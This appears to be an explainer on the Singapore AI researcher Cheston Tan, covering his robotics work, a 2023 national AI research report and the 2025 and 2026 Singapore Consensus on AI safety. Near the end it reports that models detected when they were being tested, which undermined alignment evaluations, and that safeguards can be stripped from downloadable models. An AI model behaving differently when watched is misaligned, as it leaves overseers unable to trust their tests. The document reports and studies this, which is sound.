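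English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was consistently among the weakest. The researchers scored each language by subtracting losses from wins and dividing by the number of games. Google's Gemma model scored −0.22 at noughts and crosses in German and +0.25 in English. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its score rose to +0.20, so most of its difficulty came from reasoning in German rather than reading the board. Reasoning in English helped much less in Kuhn Poker, where language had made little difference.

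Cheng and colleagues also found that two of the models often didn't mention the winning strategy for Nim, a game of removing objects from piles, when they played in Arabic or Hebrew, although they could state it in other languages. So a low TextArena rating can reflect the language of the game rather than a missing skill. The experiment used only models with about four billion parameters, so the gaps may be smaller in the much larger models that most people use.

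### Current robotics projects

A*STAR names Tan as one of five key researchers in embodied AI and lists three main projects. The only one he is documented as leading is Collab AI, and his grant for it ended in 2023. The contacts for the other two are colleagues:

- **A robotics foundation model for manufacturing**, a general model that should help robots learn complex assembly work faster. The contact is Zhang Jingbing of A*STAR's Advanced Remanufacturing and Technology Centre.
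- **SEAN**, which is building a test site for human-shaped robots in the aerospace industry and collecting training data from robots that people operate remotely. The contact is Yau Wei Yun of I2R.

No available document credits Tan with leading either project, and being a contact does not necessarily make him the leader. He may have some responsibility for this work as head of embodied AI and robotics at IAIC. A*STAR also has several robotics teams with other contacts, including Kenneth Kwok for a cognitive robotics team at IHPC whose work on human-robot collaboration is close to Tan's. *Scientist (SRA/ARM), SIMTech* (2026) advertised a post at another A*STAR institute, SIMTech, on controlling human-shaped robots at the level of individual joints.

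A*STAR has continued to pursue the aims of Collab AI since the original grant ended. In the April 2026 notice for IAIC, it was recruiting for a group that wants robots to become "peer-like co-workers" in manufacturing, trade and connectivity. The notice does not name the group's leader.

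## What part has he played in AI policy and safety?

Tan has contributed to AI policy and safety mainly as one expert in a larger group. He was one of eight researchers on the team behind Singapore's 2023 report on the foundations of AI, and one of more than 100 contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international report on research priorities in AI safety. Neither report identifies any passage as his. The main source for his views in his own words is a short 2019 interview about work and skills rather than safety.

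### His own views in 2019

In *Breaking through new frontiers*, an interview with BrightSparks, Tan linked his research to Singapore's ageing population and shrinking workforce. He said AI had to go together with "traditional automation and process redesign". A hospital short of nurses, for example, might gain as much from reorganising its rounds as from buying a robot.

He also warned students of "a real risk" that the field would suffer a "bubble-burst". AI had already been through two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed after high expectations. He advised them to learn software engineering, critical thinking and communication as well as AI tools, which "will come and go".

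Tan gave no date or probability for a collapse, so his warning is hard to judge as a forecast. AI has boomed since then. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400% in a year, and AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. Spending on that scale could still end badly. His advice is sound either way, because tools also go out of date during a boom.

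There is no known later interview with him on these subjects. The Singapore Conference on AI published a biography of him for its April 2025 meeting, but it contains no opinion on safety.

### The 2023 report on the foundations of AI

The National Research Foundation commissioned the 2023 report to identify long-term AI research that Singapore should consider funding. Yew-Soon Ong, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University and A*STAR's chief AI scientist, led the team. It worked from August 2021 to January 2023 and held workshops with experts, officials, companies and the public. Four researchers from abroad reviewed the result.

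The team found that Singapore's AI publications from 2018 to 2021 received 3.51 times the citations expected for their subject, the highest ratio in the world. But Singapore produced only 3,767 publications, compared with almost 86,000 from China, so it had reason to choose its research topics carefully.

#### The four foundations

Ong's team proposed four foundations intended to hold even if the main technique in AI was no longer deep learning, the layered neural networks behind most current systems.

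**Responsible AI** should be trustworthy, safe, resilient, ethical and humane. The team used "safe" narrowly, to mean protecting privacy, data and confidentiality. "Resilient" covers resistance to attack, such as when someone sticks tape on a stop sign and a self-driving car mistakes it for a speed limit sign. "Humane" includes alignment with human values. The team also mentioned the risk of AI "redesigning itself uncontrollably", but its technical discussion of this foundation is largely about bias and attacks on models.

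The team believed that Singapore was neglecting responsible AI, but it misdescribed its evidence. It found 103 articles on responsible AI with a Singapore affiliation, only nine of which had it as their main topic, compared with 70 out of 150 worldwide. It then presented these proportions, 9% and 47%, as the shares of all AI articles in Singapore and worldwide that were related to responsible AI. The percentages came from a small sample of articles already about responsible AI, so they cannot show how much AI research is on the subject.

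**Sustainable AI** aims to reduce the data, computing power and energy that AI needs. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, although the team mistakenly described this as growth in model size. The team also cited an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, produced 96 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 40 days. Sustainable AI also includes using AI for environmental and social goals, such as running a water system's pumps with less power.

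**Rationalizable AI** behaves in ways that people can explain, including what caused a given result. The team's best example is a medical system that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Someone who can read the rule can spot the mistake, but the rule would improve the system's score on an accuracy test that used the same records.

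**Synergistic AI** is the closest of the four to Tan's research. It covers different AI components working together in a physical machine, and people and machines making up for each other's weaknesses. Ong's team argued that AI already beat people at some tasks but performed poorly in unfamiliar situations and had trouble modelling what people are thinking. The team therefore expected people and AI to do better together. The obstacles it listed included AI's lack of common sense, its limited experience of the physical world, and the lack of shared understanding between people and machines.

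#### Recommendations

The team recommended heavy spending on computing in the short term, so that Singapore could attract researchers who want to run large experiments. It cited advice from Hyperion, an analyst firm, to increase investment in the country's two or three largest supercomputers by 30–40% a year for three years. That would more than double the investment. Singapore's new national supercomputer had 352 AI chips, while Meta was building one with 16,000.

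In the long term, the team wanted Singapore to invest in methods that need much less computing power. The two aims are in tension, since researchers who come for large machines may have little interest in working without them. The team's only response was to give the aims different timescales.

Its other main proposals were:

- a research centre for human-AI synergy, with a roadmap for the next five to ten years and staff from both computing and the behavioural sciences;
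- measures of success that go beyond publications to AI's effects in the real world;
- AI as a core subject for undergraduates and an introduction to it in schools;
- a common data policy, so that researchers in different agencies can use the same high-quality data.

Officials appear to have taken the report seriously. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* calls it "a key reference" for the country's research priorities, and names responsible, resource-efficient and reasoning AI as the top areas. The first two closely match foundations in the report, and reasoning AI overlaps with the report's rationalizable AI. The report's synergistic AI has no clear counterpart among the three.

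#### Tan's share of the work

The contributors' list does not say who wrote what, but several passages are close to Tan's work. The discussion of synergistic AI cites the survey of embodied AI that he co-wrote, and the overview of Singapore's research describes Collab AI, the manufacturing programme for which he held the grant. The part on human-AI synergy gives the ageing population and labour shortage as reasons to invest, as he had in 2019.

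He may well have drafted some of this, but others could have too. More than 30 people outside the core team also contributed, including Kenneth Kwok and Joo-Hwee Lim, two A*STAR colleagues in related fields. The argument about ageing was also common in Singapore, so its inclusion doesn't show who wrote it.

According to a disclaimer, the report's contents and opinions "belong to the study team" and may not represent those of the National Research Foundation. Tan is a named member of that team, so he shares responsibility for the whole report, including the parts furthest from his own field.

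### The 2025 Singapore Consensus

Tan's next documented contribution was to a report on safety in a much broader sense. On 26 April 2025, he took part in that year's Singapore Conference on AI, which was devoted to AI safety. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which defines safe AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". The Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the Consensus as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries.

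The Consensus is about technical research and does not recommend laws or policies. It follows the principle of "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection in case one fails, and divides research into three areas:

- **Development** is about building trustworthy systems. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle refunds. It has to specify what the agent may do, for example by setting a limit on each refund, then build the agent and verify that it keeps to the limit. It also has to check that the limit was the right one, since an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still fail the customers.
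- **Assessment** is about finding out how likely and how severe the harms from a system are. Researchers need better tests of what a model can do, and ways for outsiders to check a developer's results. Developers and governments can then set thresholds, such as a level of hacking ability that would rule out a release.
- **Control** is about monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when it goes wrong. In the refund example, this might mean software that notices an unusual run of payments and stops the agent.

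Tan's closest work to any of this is in assessment, since some of TextArena's games test how well a model deceives other players.

#### What being listed means

The paper's online record lists 88 authors, including Tan, and its contributors' pages name more than 100 people. A committee drafted the paper and revised it after participants commented. Tan therefore had a chance to influence the text, but there is no public record of what he suggested or whether the committee adopted it.

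Tan's name does not commit A*STAR to the Consensus, because the report states that contributors gave their views as individuals. The next edition has a similar note. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's copy of that edition, the note says contributors' views are "in their individual capacities" and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations.

Being listed as a contributor also doesn't show that he agrees with every priority. The process was designed to find broad agreement, and someone can accept a list of worthwhile research topics while disagreeing with other contributors about which matters most. He presumably thought the exercise worthwhile and had no objection serious enough to withhold his name. His name there doesn't show how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, or whether he would support limits on AI development. The 2023 report is better evidence of his views because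 the team of eight that wrote it had far more control over the text, and its disclaimer attributes the opinions to them.

### The 2026 edition

The Singapore Conference on AI calls the Consensus a "living document", and a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to a new edition that July. Cheston Tan is not among its contributors. The only contributor affiliated with A*STAR is Tan Yong Khiam, a different person, who also works at Nanyang Technological University. Bryan Low, who served with Cheston Tan on the 2023 team, is also a contributor.

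*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes its list as the conference participants who contributed that year, so Tan is most likely absent because he did not attend. His absence is not a sign that he changed his mind about the first edition.

The new edition keeps the three original areas and adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that other safeguards do not prevent. One example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person who obtained dangerous instructions from a model would still struggle to get the materials. Resilience became a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

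They also updated the priorities. They estimated that models anyone can download were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove the safeguards from downloaded models. Some models had also begun to detect when researchers were testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much of this test awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. This weakens the whole assessment area, because release decisions depend on models behaving in tests as they would in use.

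A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. "Least privilege", for instance, means giving an agent access only to what its task requires, and "interruptibility" means people can stop it while it is working. The report found that some of these principles were already fairly easy to apply, while methods for groups of interacting agents were still at the research stage.

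They also acknowledged that a research agenda has limits. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so they called for stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.
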